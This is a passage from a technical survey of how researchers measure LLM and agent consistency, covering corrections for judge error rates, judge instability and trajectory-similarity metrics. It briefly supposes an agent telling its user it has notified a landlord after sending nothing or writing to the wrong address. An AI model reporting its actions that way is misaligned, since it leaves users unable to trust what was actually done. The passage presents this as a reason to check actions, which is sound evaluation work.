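The balanced judge is close here partly by luck, because its two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the true rate were 0.90, the observed rate would be 0.82, and if the true rate were 0.05, the observed rate would be 0.14. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation for judges that mark answers right or wrong, and shows that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − r) and too low when it is above. This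 point is 0.50 for the balanced judge and 0.86 for the lenient one, so the lenient judge overstates the consistency of all but the most consistent models.

The judge's errors also shrink the observed difference between models. If two models' true agreement rates differ by 0.20, their observed rates differ by 0.20 × (r − f), which is 0.16 with the balanced judge and 0.13 with the lenient one.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction:

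true agreement = (observed agreement − f) / (r − f)

For the lenient judge, this is (0.56 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.40. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Applied to TER, with r = 0.95 and f = 0.22, the formula lowers the share of equivalent pairs among all 4,166 from τ²-bench from the judge's figure of about 52% to 41%. This assumes that the error rates also hold for pairs in which both runs failed, which the database check could not test.

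In practice r and f are estimated from pairs that people have labeled, so they are uncertain too. Suppose people label 100 random pairs, of which 40 are equivalent, and the judge rates so many pairs that its observed rate is almost exact. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives a margin of error of about ±0.07 for the balanced judge and ±0.11 for the lenient one. The 100 human labels alone give ±0.10, so a researcher would do better to ignore the lenient judge's verdicts and report the human ones.

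Kim and colleagues applied the correction to real data. On their 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 correctly labeled 61 of the 70 similar pairs as similar (r = 0.87) and wrongly labeled 3 of the 94 different pairs as similar (f = 0.03). The correction barely changed the overlap between different AI reviewers, from 20.7% to 20.9%, but it reduced the overlap between human reviewers from 6.0% to 3.4%. This raised the ratio of AI overlap to human overlap from about 3.5 to about 6.

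Much of that change depends on three errors. With five errors instead of three, the corrected human figure would be below 1%. The labeled set also contained no pairs of human criticisms, so Kim and colleagues had to assume that the judge makes errors on them at the same rate as on the labeled pairs.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by r − f, so it becomes unstable when the two are close. If they are equal, the verdicts contain no information about equivalence, even though the judge's accuracy may be high. For example, if 90% of pairs are equivalent, a judge that always answers yes has r and f both equal to 1 but still agrees with people 90% of the time. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends reporting chance-corrected agreement as well as raw agreement.

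The correction also fails when the observed rate is below f, because the corrected rate is negative. In the extreme case, the judge flags nothing and the formula can't recover a rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations between customers and a commercial agent in which a judge flagged no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23.

A less visible failure occurs when r or f differs between the models being compared. Suppose models A and B both have a true agreement rate of 0.40, but B writes every reply to the same template, so the judge more often overlooks real differences between its replies. Let r be 0.90 for both, and f be 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B. The observed rates are then 0.42 for A and 0.54 for B. If the researcher measures the error rates on A's replies and uses them to correct both models, the corrected rates are 0.40 for A and 0.55 for B. The correction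 has widened the false gap between the models from 0.12 to 0.15.

A judge's error rate can differ between tasks and between agents. Bouchard and Chauhan's judge recognized 87% of pairs of successful runs as equivalent on the airline tasks, but about 97% on the other two types of task. For one agent on the airline tasks, Qwen2.5-7B, it recognized only 7 of 13 pairs.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where the correction made a wrong result much worse. The judges marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong, and an answer key gave the models' true accuracy. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B according to the key, but 12.7 points less accurate according to the judge Mistral Large. For this judge, r − f was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Correcting both models with one shared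 pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model brought the estimated gap close to zero, but its 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++, which starts from the human labels:

estimate = human rate on labeled items + λ × (judge's rate on all items − judge's rate on labeled items)

The multiplier λ depends on how informative the judge is. With a poor judge, λ is close to zero, so the estimate falls back on the human labels instead of dividing by a tiny number. Each model needs its own labeled items. On the biology questions, PPI++ put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8, so it didn't fully solve the problem either.

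None of these corrections can fix the result for a single request, because r and f describe only averages over many pairs. One vague reply to the baker might cause errors in all nine pairs that include it. The formula applies to agreement rates, not to entropy or a count of groups.

### Judges that contradict themselves

Judges also vary between runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini which of two responses was better, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one, and on one question 56% did. Yagubyan had chosen pairs of similar quality, which makes reversals more likely. The order of the responses was also randomized, which may explain some of the reversals. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

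When Yagubyan reworded the judging prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of the 29 questions.

GPT-4o-mini also favored the response labeled as first on 21 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan interprets this mainly as a bias toward the first position, but GPT-4o-mini had written those responses, so it may have been favoring its own work. Earlier studies that Yagubyan reviews found that judges also respond to length, formatting and the number of bullet points.

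All this evidence comes from judges that chose the better response, and judges of equivalence may behave differently. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that reversals and disagreements with people depend on how close the two responses are. For equivalence, the difficult pairs would be borderline ones, such as one response that advises signing and another that advises signing only if a condition is met. In *TrustJudge* (2025), most violations of transitivity came from ties, the verdict most like "equivalent".

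It is easier to test whether order affects a judge's verdicts on equivalence than on preference, because "X is equivalent to Y" and "Y is equivalent to X" are the same claim. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes a score for how often a judge's preference conflicts with itself when the order is reversed. For equivalence, the researcher only has to reverse the order and count the pairs whose verdict changes.

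Asking the judge the same question repeatedly reduces random variation but doesn't correct a consistent error. Yagubyan found that a majority vote over 11 trials matched the majority over 50 trials 95% of the time on average, but the 50-trial majority can itself be wrong. If a judge calls two conflicting replies equivalent 70% of the time, a majority vote over 11 trials will be wrong 92% of the time.

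A judge can also be very stable and still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 92.3%, but Llama's scores matched human ratings less closely than Qwen's. The gap between stability and agreement with people is much larger in *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), where a judge marked and categorized passages in AI-generated stories. For stories in Hausa, the passages it marked in different runs overlapped with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Its score against passages marked by people was 0.08, or 0.20 with credit for partial overlap.

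### Errors that several judges share

Using a second judge helps only if it makes different errors. In Kim and colleagues' test, four judges from three companies had the same accuracy, 92.7%, but this doesn't show whether they were wrong about the same pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at individual errors and found that judges were often wrong on the same items. On 23 items that human raters had marked as failing a criterion, no judge agreed with the raters on more than eight.

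When judges all disagree with human raters, the raters may be the ones who are wrong. In the same study, all five judges gave a middling mark for accuracy to two answers that most raters had placed at the top level. The three language models among the judges identified the same false statements, including the claim that an SD card needs no power supply. The raters had probably missed these errors.

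Fiedler's biology questions show that judges from different companies can err in the same direction. The first judge was from Mistral and the second, Gemma 4 31B, was from Google. Both were much less reliable on Gemma 3's answers than on Qwen's, and both ranked the two models in the wrong order, so a researcher might have taken their agreement as confirmation of the wrong ranking.

The newest judges also make systematic errors. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol's judgments of whether responses contained certain facts with those of three annotators. The model never credited a fact that most annotators had rejected, but it missed 14.2% of those most had accepted, typically because the response paraphrased the fact. A judge of equivalence with the same weakness would have a low f but make models that vary their phrasing look less consistent than they are.

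### A procedure for using a judge

Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models on 100 business questions, running each question ten times on each model. The researcher should first write down the criterion for equivalence and try it on a few dozen pairs of replies, because borderline cases only show up in real replies. The researcher should then explain in the judge's prompt how to treat these cases, including whether a conditional recommendation counts as equivalent to an unconditional one.

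Next, two people should independently label about 100 random pairs from each model, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The pairs have to come from the same questions as the rest of the study, because r and f may differ on other questions. They should be random because obvious matches and mismatches make a judge look more accurate than it is. How often the two people agree also shows whether the criterion is clear enough to apply consistently.

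The researcher should use two judges from different companies, ideally unrelated to the models under test. Each judge should see each pair in both orders, several times, and the researcher should average that judge's verdicts on the pair. With 100 questions, two judges, two orders and three repeats, judging all 45 pairs per question would take 54,000 verdicts per model. Judging ten random pairs per question would take 12,000, and the average over the 100 questions would still be fairly precise.

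The results should include the raw agreement rate under each judge, the corrected rate with its margin of error, and r and f for each model. If r − f is small for either model, the human labels alone are the better estimate. If the first model is more consistent under one judge and the second is more consistent under the other, the study hasn't established which model is more consistent, and averaging the two judges' results would hide the disagreement.

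## Comparing what agents did: similarity of trajectories

Suppose the owner of the two bakeries decides to close the second shop and asks an agent with access to the shop's email to give the landlord notice. The agent's trajectory records which files it opened, whom it wrote to and what it sent. A program can compare the trajectories of two runs without asking a judge whether the runs are equivalent.

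The agent's last message to its user is a much poorer basis for comparison than its actions. An agent could write "I've let the landlord know" after sending the notice, sending it to the wrong address or sending nothing. Final messages can also differ between runs that took the same actions. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, even when the runs had called the same tools in the same order.

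Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested how much a reader can learn from the reply alone. A script correctly handled every refund request at a simulated support desk, and Mohammadi then made 300 faulty versions of its runs, each with a single edit. Four of the six types of fault, including a refund of the wrong amount, left the reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these four types and none of 100 correct runs.

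A real agent's final messages probably reveal more about what it did than these scripted ones. The script's reply always stated the authorized refund, even when the edited run had paid a different amount. When Mohammadi ran a real agent, all 20 of its refund replies stated the amount it had actually refunded.

Bouchard and Chauhan compared how well consistency between final messages and consistency between actions predicted success on their customer-service and tool-use tasks. The average AUROC was 0.603 for messages and 0.705 for actions. This gap somewhat overstates the advantage of actions, because the average for actions uses the best of four measures for each agent and benchmark, while there was only one measure for messages. For one agent on the airline tasks, consistency between final messages reached an AUROC of 0.832.

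### Five ways to compare two runs

The simplest way to compare actions is to check whether two runs begin with the same type of action. This comparison is always fair because both runs start from the same request, but it often reveals little. On τ²-bench, agents usually begin with a message to the customer, and Bouchard and Chauhan found that agreement on the first action typically predicted success no better than chance.

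Overlap of action sets, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of action types that appear in both runs divided by the number that appear in either. It ignores order and repetition.

Divergence of action frequencies takes repetition into account. Let p and q be the shares of each type of action in the two runs, and let H be entropy in bits. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = H((p + q)/2) − [H(p) + H(q)]/2

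The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no action type in common, so subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity score.

Normalized edit distance also takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence of actions into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. One minus this distance is the edit similarity. The table compares three runs with a run that searches, reads and then writes:

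| Second run | First action | Set overlap | Frequency similarity | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read, search, write | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| search, search, read, write | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| search, read | 1 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

The run in the top row does the same three things in a different order and has the lowest edit similarity. The run in the bottom row never writes anything, but its edit similarity is twice as high. Whether order matters depends on the task. An agent can look up the landlord's address before or after reading the lease, but it should read the lease before sending the notice.

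Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and found that agents' action frequencies were substantially more consistent than their action sequences. They concluded that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary the order. Part of that gap comes from the formulas. Suppose one ten-step run uses each of two tools five times, and a second run is identical except that one step uses the other tool, making the split six to four. The frequency similarity is 0.99 and the edit similarity is 0.90, even though no steps were reordered.

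A fairer test would count the edits that remain after accounting for differences in which actions occurred. That number is the edit distance minus the smallest number of changes needed if order didn't matter. In the table, this leaves two edits for the swapped runs, both due to order, and none for the runs with one replaced step.

All four measures depend on what counts as a type of action. Bouchard and Chauhan treat every message to the user as one type, so "you qualify for a refund" and "you don't qualify" count as the same action. Some coding agents can only use a command line, so any two of their runs would have a set overlap of 1 unless the researcher first sorted the commands into types.

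A fifth measure, argument overlap, compares the arguments of tool calls, such as an email's recipient, subject and text. It is the number of argument values that two calls share divided by the number of distinct values across both, averaged over the calls.

Suppose three runs of the baker's agent each look up the landlord's contact details and then send one email. The first run sends the notice to the landlord. The second sends the same subject and text to the staff mailing list. The third sends the landlord the same notice in different words.

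| Runs compared | First four measures | Overlap of lookup calls | Overlap of email calls | Average argument overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second (different recipient) | 1 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.75 |
| First and third (different wording) | 1 | 1 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.60 |

The first four measures show no difference in either pair. Argument overlap shows a difference in both, but it wrongly scores the harmless rewording as the larger one, because the rewording changes two values and the misdirected email changes one.

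### Same tools, different arguments

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* is by Yagubyan, who also wrote the study of judges that contradict themselves. It measured the consistency of tool sequences and arguments separately, on 19 tasks such as scheduling a meeting and adding up the value of an inventory. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, ran each task ten times, producing 1,140 trajectories.

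Average edit similarity between tool sequences was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 0.90. Average argument overlap was 0.69, with an interval from 0.64 to 0.74. The table shows the averages for each type of task:

| Type of task | Tool-sequence similarity | Argument overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Several different tools | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Finding information | 0.89 | 0.65 |
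| Calculation | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Ambiguous requests | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Yagubyan infers that models have learned stable procedures and vary in how they fill in the details. This is plausible, but the two scores are not directly comparable. Models had only ten tools to choose from, while an argument can be any text, and the program counted "Alice" and "alice" as different values.

The argument score also falls when the tools differ. The program paired the calls in two runs by position and gave a pair zero if the calls used different tools. If one run searches twice and then reads and writes, and another searches once and then reads and writes, only the first of the three pairs uses the same tool. The argument overlap can therefore be at most 0.33, though the edit similarity of the sequences is 0.75. Yagubyan acknowledges that the measure mixes differences in tools with differences in arguments.

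Ambiguous requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", had much lower argument overlap than the other tasks (0.52 against 0.72). Yagubyan concludes that clearer requests would improve consistency more than a better model would. But the paper reports the two effects on different scales. It gives the effect of ambiguity as a difference in means of 0.74 standard deviations, and the effect of the model as the share of variance it explains, 0.08. Converted to a share of variance, the effect of ambiguity is also about 0.08. Differences between six models can explain a few percent of the variance by chance alone, so ambiguity may still matter more, but by much less than the two published figures suggest.

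When two runs differed, 60% of the first differences came in the first two steps. Yagubyan therefore recommends checking only the first two tool calls against a reference run. However, these runs were very short, averaging 1.9 calls on the easy tasks and 3.0 on the hard ones. In a run of three calls, the first two make up 67% of the steps, so 60% is about what you'd expect if runs were equally likely to first differ at any step.

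The study also tested whether consistency is correlated with correctness. A program marked a run correct if the agent used the required tools, its key arguments passed checks, and its reply addressed the request. For combinations of model and task with a sequence similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Argument overlap had a correlation of 0.12 with correctness, which was not statistically significant, and Yagubyan calls differences in arguments benign.

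Some of the first result follows from the marking scheme, since leaving out a required tool makes a run incorrect and also lowers the similarity of its sequence. Harder tasks could also lower both correctness and similarity. It is unclear how far the result extends beyond ordinary tool calls. *Skill Roulette* (2026) studies whether coding agents open a skill, a written procedure that may affect later decisions, and notes that Yagubyan's findings do not establish how repeatable that choice is.

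### When an argument decides the harm

The claim that argument differences are benign has less support than the result for tool sequences. The published correlation and p-value imply about 75 data points, which gives a 95% interval for the correlation from about −0.11 to 0.34. That interval includes 0.32, the correlation Yagubyan found for tool sequences, so the data don't rule out that arguments matter as much as tools do.

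The marking scheme also ignored some differences in arguments, so those differences could not make a run fail. For the request about tomorrow's meetings, it accepted any run that listed the calendar events, whatever dates the agent entered. Arguments varied most on ambiguous requests, and the scheme did not check them for at least one of those requests.

On more definite tasks, the scheme treats some arguments as decisive. One task is to schedule a design review for March 2 at 2 p.m., which needs a single call to the calendar tool. Every run could make that one call, giving a sequence similarity of 1, and still put the meeting on the wrong day, which the scheme would mark as incorrect. Some arguments can therefore be critical even when average overlap has a near-zero correlation, provided that most of the variation comes from phrasing.

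Customer-service agents often face the same risk. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested. Two of Mohammadi's edited faults keep the same tools in the same order, but refunding an unauthorized amount always broke the outcome, while looking up the returns policy for an invented product code never did.

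A researcher can handle this by deciding in advance which arguments matter for each tool. For an email, these might be the recipient and any attachments, and for a refund, the account and the amount. The program should first convert values to a common format, so that "March 2" and "2026-03-02" match, and then calculate the agreement rate on those arguments alone. A judge can compare the free text separately. For the baker's three runs, the tool-sequence similarity is 1, but only one of the three pairs agrees on the recipient.

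### Adding up disagreement over a whole run

Edit distance counts every insertion, deletion or substitution equally, wherever it occurs. In October 2026, Abichandani and colleagues proposed recursive semantic divergence, a measure that compares the meaning of actions and gives more weight to earlier differences.

The first step assigns a distance to each pair of actions: 0 if each entails the other, 1 if either contradicts the other, and 0.5 otherwise. GPT-4.1 was the entailment model for both messages and tool calls.

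The second step adds up the distances over two independent runs from the same starting point. Let aₜ and a′ₜ be the actions at step t, counting from zero, and let d be the distance between them. The divergence U is the expected value of the sum

U = E[Σₜ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ)]

The discount factor γ was 0.8, so a contradiction adds 1 at the first step, 0.8 at the second and 0.64 at the third. U cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

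In an example from the paper, one run books a hotel, then a flight, and confirms, while the other books the flight first. GPT-4.1 labels the first two pairs of actions contradictions and the two confirmations equivalent, so the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. Two runs that make the same bookings in the same order but end with contradictory confirmations would score only 0.64, though the customer would care much more about the confirmations than about the order of the bookings.

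Matching runs by step number also penalizes a single inserted step heavily. Suppose two runs take the same five actions, all different from one another, but one run begins with an extra lookup. No pair of steps matches, so the sum is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36, the highest possible for five steps, even though the edit similarity is 0.83. If the extra lookup came at the end, it would add nothing to the sum, because the calculation stops at the end of the shorter run. Abichandani and colleagues chose not to realign runs after they diverge, so that the score would reflect differences in the path itself.

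Edit distance can avoid this problem because calculating it also shows which actions in the two runs correspond. A researcher could then compare the arguments or meanings of those actions and count the lookup as one difference.

The third step is a learned estimate, which avoids running the agent many times from every point in a conversation. An embedding model converts the conversation so far into a vector z, and a small neural network turns this into another vector, φ(z). For two histories, the predicted divergence is

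α(‖φ(z₁)‖² + ‖φ(z₂)‖²) + β × angle between φ(z₁) and φ(z₂)

where α and β are fixed positive numbers. The team trained the network on pairs of recorded runs of the same task. Its target was the discounted distance over the next three steps plus, if both runs continued, the network's own discounted prediction for the rest. This is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

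To estimate how consistent the agent will be from a given point, the program compares the history up to that point with itself. The angle is then zero, which leaves 2α‖φ(z)‖². A long vector φ(z) means independent runs from this point are likely to diverge. The estimate takes one pass through the network and no further runs.

GPT-4.1's labels matched manual ones on 96.7% of 30 pairs of actions, and labels from other large language models matched GPT-4.1's on 95% to 98% of a larger sample. Labels from DeBERTa, the type of small classifier common in work on semantic entropy, matched on only 41.6%. But GPT-4.1 labeled every sampled pair of calls to different tools a contradiction, along with 93.9% of pairs that used the same tool with different arguments. For tool calls, the measure is therefore close to a test of whether the calls are identical. It seems odd to call two different actions, such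 as searching for a flight and reading a booking, contradictory.

### Training agents to diverge less

Abichandani and colleagues then used the estimate to fine-tune small Qwen models with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward when the predicted divergence was lower. The reward did not measure whether the agent was succeeding.

The experiments covered four models on τ²-bench and on ToolSandbox, a set of general tool-use tasks. For the two older models, each benchmark had eight test tasks with eight runs per task. The main measure was the coefficient of variation of a progress score (its standard deviation divided by its mean). The coefficient fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50.5%, and final progress rose in all eight.

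The coefficient of variation fell partly because performance improved, since a higher mean lowers the coefficient even if the runs are just as spread out. For the 3-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, the coefficient fell from 1.32 to 0.91 while the average score rose from 0.200 to 0.274. Multiplying the two gives a rough standard deviation of 0.26 before training and 0.25 after, so the spread hardly changed. On ToolSandbox, the same calculation shows that the standard deviation fell from 0.24 to 0.15.

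Direct measurements of the divergence were equally mixed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but stayed at about 0.87 on τ²-bench. That model's coefficient of variation on τ²-bench also rose by 14.2%. Abichandani and colleagues traced the rise to one task on which training had made failure more common. Average progress on that task fell from 0.375 to 0.125. The runs also became more alike, partly because more of them failed, and the standard deviation fell from 0.518 to 0.354.

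An agent that always gave the same useless reply would have a divergence of zero. The researchers think training avoided this because it started from runs by a competent agent, and they expect that starting from a weaker agent would also require a reward for correctness. But on ToolSandbox, adding a reward for progress made both consistency and average progress slightly worse. They suspect the progress reward was too sparse, because agents sometimes made most of their progress in the last few turns.

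### Steps, commands and patches

Researchers have also compared agents by cruder features, such as how many steps each run takes. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether the choice of feature matters. Four coding agents each attempted 50 bug fixes five times, giving 1,000 trajectories. Mehta measured how much the number of steps varied and how similar the command sequences and final patches (the changes to the code) were.

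| Model | Variation in step count (lower is more consistent) | Command similarity | Patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17.7% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 30.3% | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.9% | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.1% | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Claude is the most consistent of the four models by step count. Its patches are the least consistent, since their similarity of 0.13 is the lowest of the four, although the paper's text calls them the most consistent. Gemini is third by step count and first on the other two measures.

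The measures were also nearly unrelated across the 200 combinations of model and task. Variation in step count correlated at 0.14 with differences between command sequences, and slightly negatively with differences between patches. Noise explains some of this, because five runs give only a rough estimate of variation. If half the variance in each score were noise, a true correlation of 0.28 would appear as 0.14. Even 0.28 would be far too weak for one measure to replace another.

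Step counts seem to reflect a stable property of each model. The four models ranked in the same order by how much their step counts varied in four of the five software projects Mehta drew tasks from. In the fifth, Gemini's step counts varied slightly less than GPT-5's. But two runs of 50 steps each can edit different files, and two runs with very different step counts can end in the same fix.

High similarity can also come from a fault. Mehta attributes part of Gemini's patch similarity to repeated command loops. On one task, all five of its runs repeated the same search and read commands until they reached the 250-step limit, without editing anything. An edit-distance measure would probably rate those runs as highly consistent. Submitting the same wrong patch every time also raises patch similarity.

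### Measures that use successful runs

*Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (Banerjee and Raichura, 2026) reduces each trajectory to 12 features, including its length, how often errors occur and the shares of steps spent searching, editing and testing. It then trains a classifier to predict from these features whether a run succeeded. SHAP splits each prediction into a contribution from each feature, such as +0.4 for being short and −0.1 for an error. The similarity of two runs is the cosine between their lists of contributions, and an agent's consistency is the average similarity over pairs of runs.

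The method needs a success label for every run used to train the classifier, so a researcher can't train one on requests like the baker's. The classifier's AUROC was only 0.690, which means its 12 features capture part of what makes a run succeed. They don't measure whether the agent understood the problem or edited the right code.

Banerjee and Raichura applied the method to 9,191 coding trajectories from six systems. They calculated how similar each system's trajectories were across all its runs, and again across repeated attempts at the same task. Only the second figure measures inconsistency between runs of the same request.

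| System | All tasks | Same task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 |

The Llama agents behaved much more alike on repeated attempts at one task than across different tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about equally consistent in both cases. The sixth system, GPT-4o, had only four tasks with enough repeats to calculate the second figure.

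The large gap between the Claude and Llama systems is harder to interpret. It disappeared when Banerjee and Raichura compared the standardized features directly. All six systems then scored between 0.28 and 0.54 over all tasks, with neither group ahead. One reason may be that SHAP measures contributions relative to the average prediction. For example, if a classifier uses only run length and treats 50 steps as average, runs of 20 and 25 steps both get positive contributions and have a cosine of 1. Runs of 48 and 53 steps also differ by five steps, but they get opposite signs and have a cosine of −1. An agent can therefore look consistent because all its runs are unlike the average run. More than half the runs in the study came from the Llama systems, so the average was probably close to their behavior. The Llama systems also shared one agent framework, so the study can't separate the model's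 effect from the framework's.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compares each run with the usual path to success, defined for each task as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. This set is computed without runs by models from the same family as the one under study. A run's adherence is the overlap between the tools it used and this set. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 long tasks, with 22 models attempting each task three times.

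Lee compared successful and failed runs within 488 combinations of model and task, so neither the model nor the task could explain a difference between them. Adherence was higher in successful runs by a small margin, 0.060 on average, and in only 59.8% of the combinations. Measures that took order into account gave similar but weaker results.

The gap was too small to distinguish from zero over the first half of a run, reached 0.015 after three quarters and was 0.039 at the end in the subset of runs used for this test. A monitor that checked only the first two calls, as Yagubyan recommends, would have missed it. Task length partly reconciles the two findings, since Toolathlon tasks take about 20 turns on average and most of Yagubyan's took two or three.

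After an agent called a tool outside the usual set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the set too. In one failed run, the agent made the same first five choices as in a successful run, then fetched a web page in a different format and made 32 more calls outside the set without writing the file it needed. Lee argues that such departures cause failure, and estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%.

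The data don't establish the causal claim. An agent that has entered a wrong argument or met an error will often try other tools to recover, so departures could result from trouble as well as cause it. A gap that appears late fits either explanation. Lee accepts that some unobserved factor could affect both adherence and success, and proposes an experiment that would push half of the drifting runs back toward the usual tools. Nobody has yet tested the estimated gain from restarting runs.

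The usual path also depends on most successful runs solving a task the same way. If half of them search the web and half query a database, neither tool passes the 50% threshold, and the path contains only what the two approaches share. Open-ended tasks often have several good approaches and may have no success labels to build a path from. A researcher could define the path from all of an agent's runs instead, but a departure would then mean only that a run was unusual for that agent. If nine of the baker's ten runs emailed the staff by mistake, the one that correctly wrote to the landlord would have the lowest agreement on the recipient.

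## Does agreement between runs signal success?

Researchers can use tasks with known answers to learn how often a run that disagrees with all the others is the only correct one. They measure agreement between runs without looking at the answers, then check whether the runs that agreed were right. If agreement predicts success on those tasks, it might also predict success on tasks that nobody can grade.

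Much depends on how often failed runs match each other. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability p, any two successful runs match, and a success never matches a failure. Let c be the chance that two failed runs match. Then

agreement rate = p² + c(1 − p)²

Agreement between runs is a good sign of success if failures never match (c = 0), because it then rises with the success rate p. But if failures always match (c = 1), a model that always fails has the same agreement rate as one that always succeeds. If half of all pairs of failures match (c = 0.5), a model that never succeeds has an agreement rate of 0.50, higher than the 0.44 of a model that succeeds 60% of the time.

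### Where consistent agents do better

Yagubyan's agents were correct more often when their tool sequences were similar, and Mehta (2026) found the same in a larger experiment, reported in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*. Mehta used a simple research agent that could search for documents, read them and submit an answer. It was given 200 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several passages. Each of four models answered every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions the ten runs contained.

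| Model | Correct, one or two sequences | Correct, four or more sequences | AUROC for predicting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 |

The AUROC figures are a little flattering, because Mehta reports the best of several consistency measures for each model on the same data.

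Difficulty explains much of the accuracy gap between consistent and inconsistent cases. A hard question can make a model both vary its behavior and answer wrongly, so Mehta sorted the questions by how often the four models got them right. Among the 132 easy questions, the gap shrank from 45 percentage points to 17 for Gemini, from 33 to 7 for GPT-5, from 18 to 11 for Llama, and from 26 to about zero for Claude. With difficulty held constant, the number of sequences explained about a quarter of the remaining variation in Gemini's accuracy, 2 to 3% for GPT-5 and Llama, and none for Claude. This control may remove too much, because each model's own results counted toward the difficulty measure. Using the average accuracy of the other three models would have been fairer.

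On the 36 hard questions the link seemed to reverse. Three of the four models did slightly better, by 4 to 6 points, in inconsistent cases than in consistent ones, where they used only one or two sequences. The scoring program marked 52 of the 61 consistent cases wrong, but a high failure rate is expected because the models mostly fail these questions.

Even that small reversal came from the marking. About 30% of the 52 answers were right but worded differently from the reference, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference, the consistent cases scored higher for all four models, by 9 to 16 points. A marking rule that rejects one phrasing will reject it in every run, so a marking fault can look like a model repeating an error. Still, roughly 36 of the 61 consistent answers were actually wrong.

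Arana and colleagues also found that disagreement predicts errors. Across four models, the entropy of five answers had an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80. By task, the AUROC was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on school math problems and 0.96 on instructions such as "List 3 colors as a JSON array with exactly 3 items".

The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because for those instructions the program compared only whether each output obeyed the rule, not what it contained. The score therefore measures how much correctness varied between runs. It can't be calculated for the baker's ten replies, which have no test of correctness.

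### Which kind of agreement predicts best

Bouchard and Chauhan compared several kinds of score on the same runs, using five models and four sets of tasks: the airline, shop and telephone-company tasks of τ²-bench and a set of general tool-use tasks. Besides scores based on agreement, they tested self-assessment, in which the model rereads the record of its own run and judges whether the run succeeded. The score comes from either the probability the model assigns to the word "true" or a verdict and probability that it states.

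Their averages over the 20 combinations of model and task set use the best score of each kind, which favors the action scores. The table therefore also includes the average for one fixed score of each kind, calculated from their full results.

| Kind of score | Best score in each combination | One fixed score | Highest single result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (four scores) | 0.705 | 0.66 (overlap of action sets) | 0.849 |
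| Self-assessment (two scores) | 0.691 | 0.64 (probability of "true") | 0.885 |
| Judged equivalence | 0.686 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Final message | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.832 |

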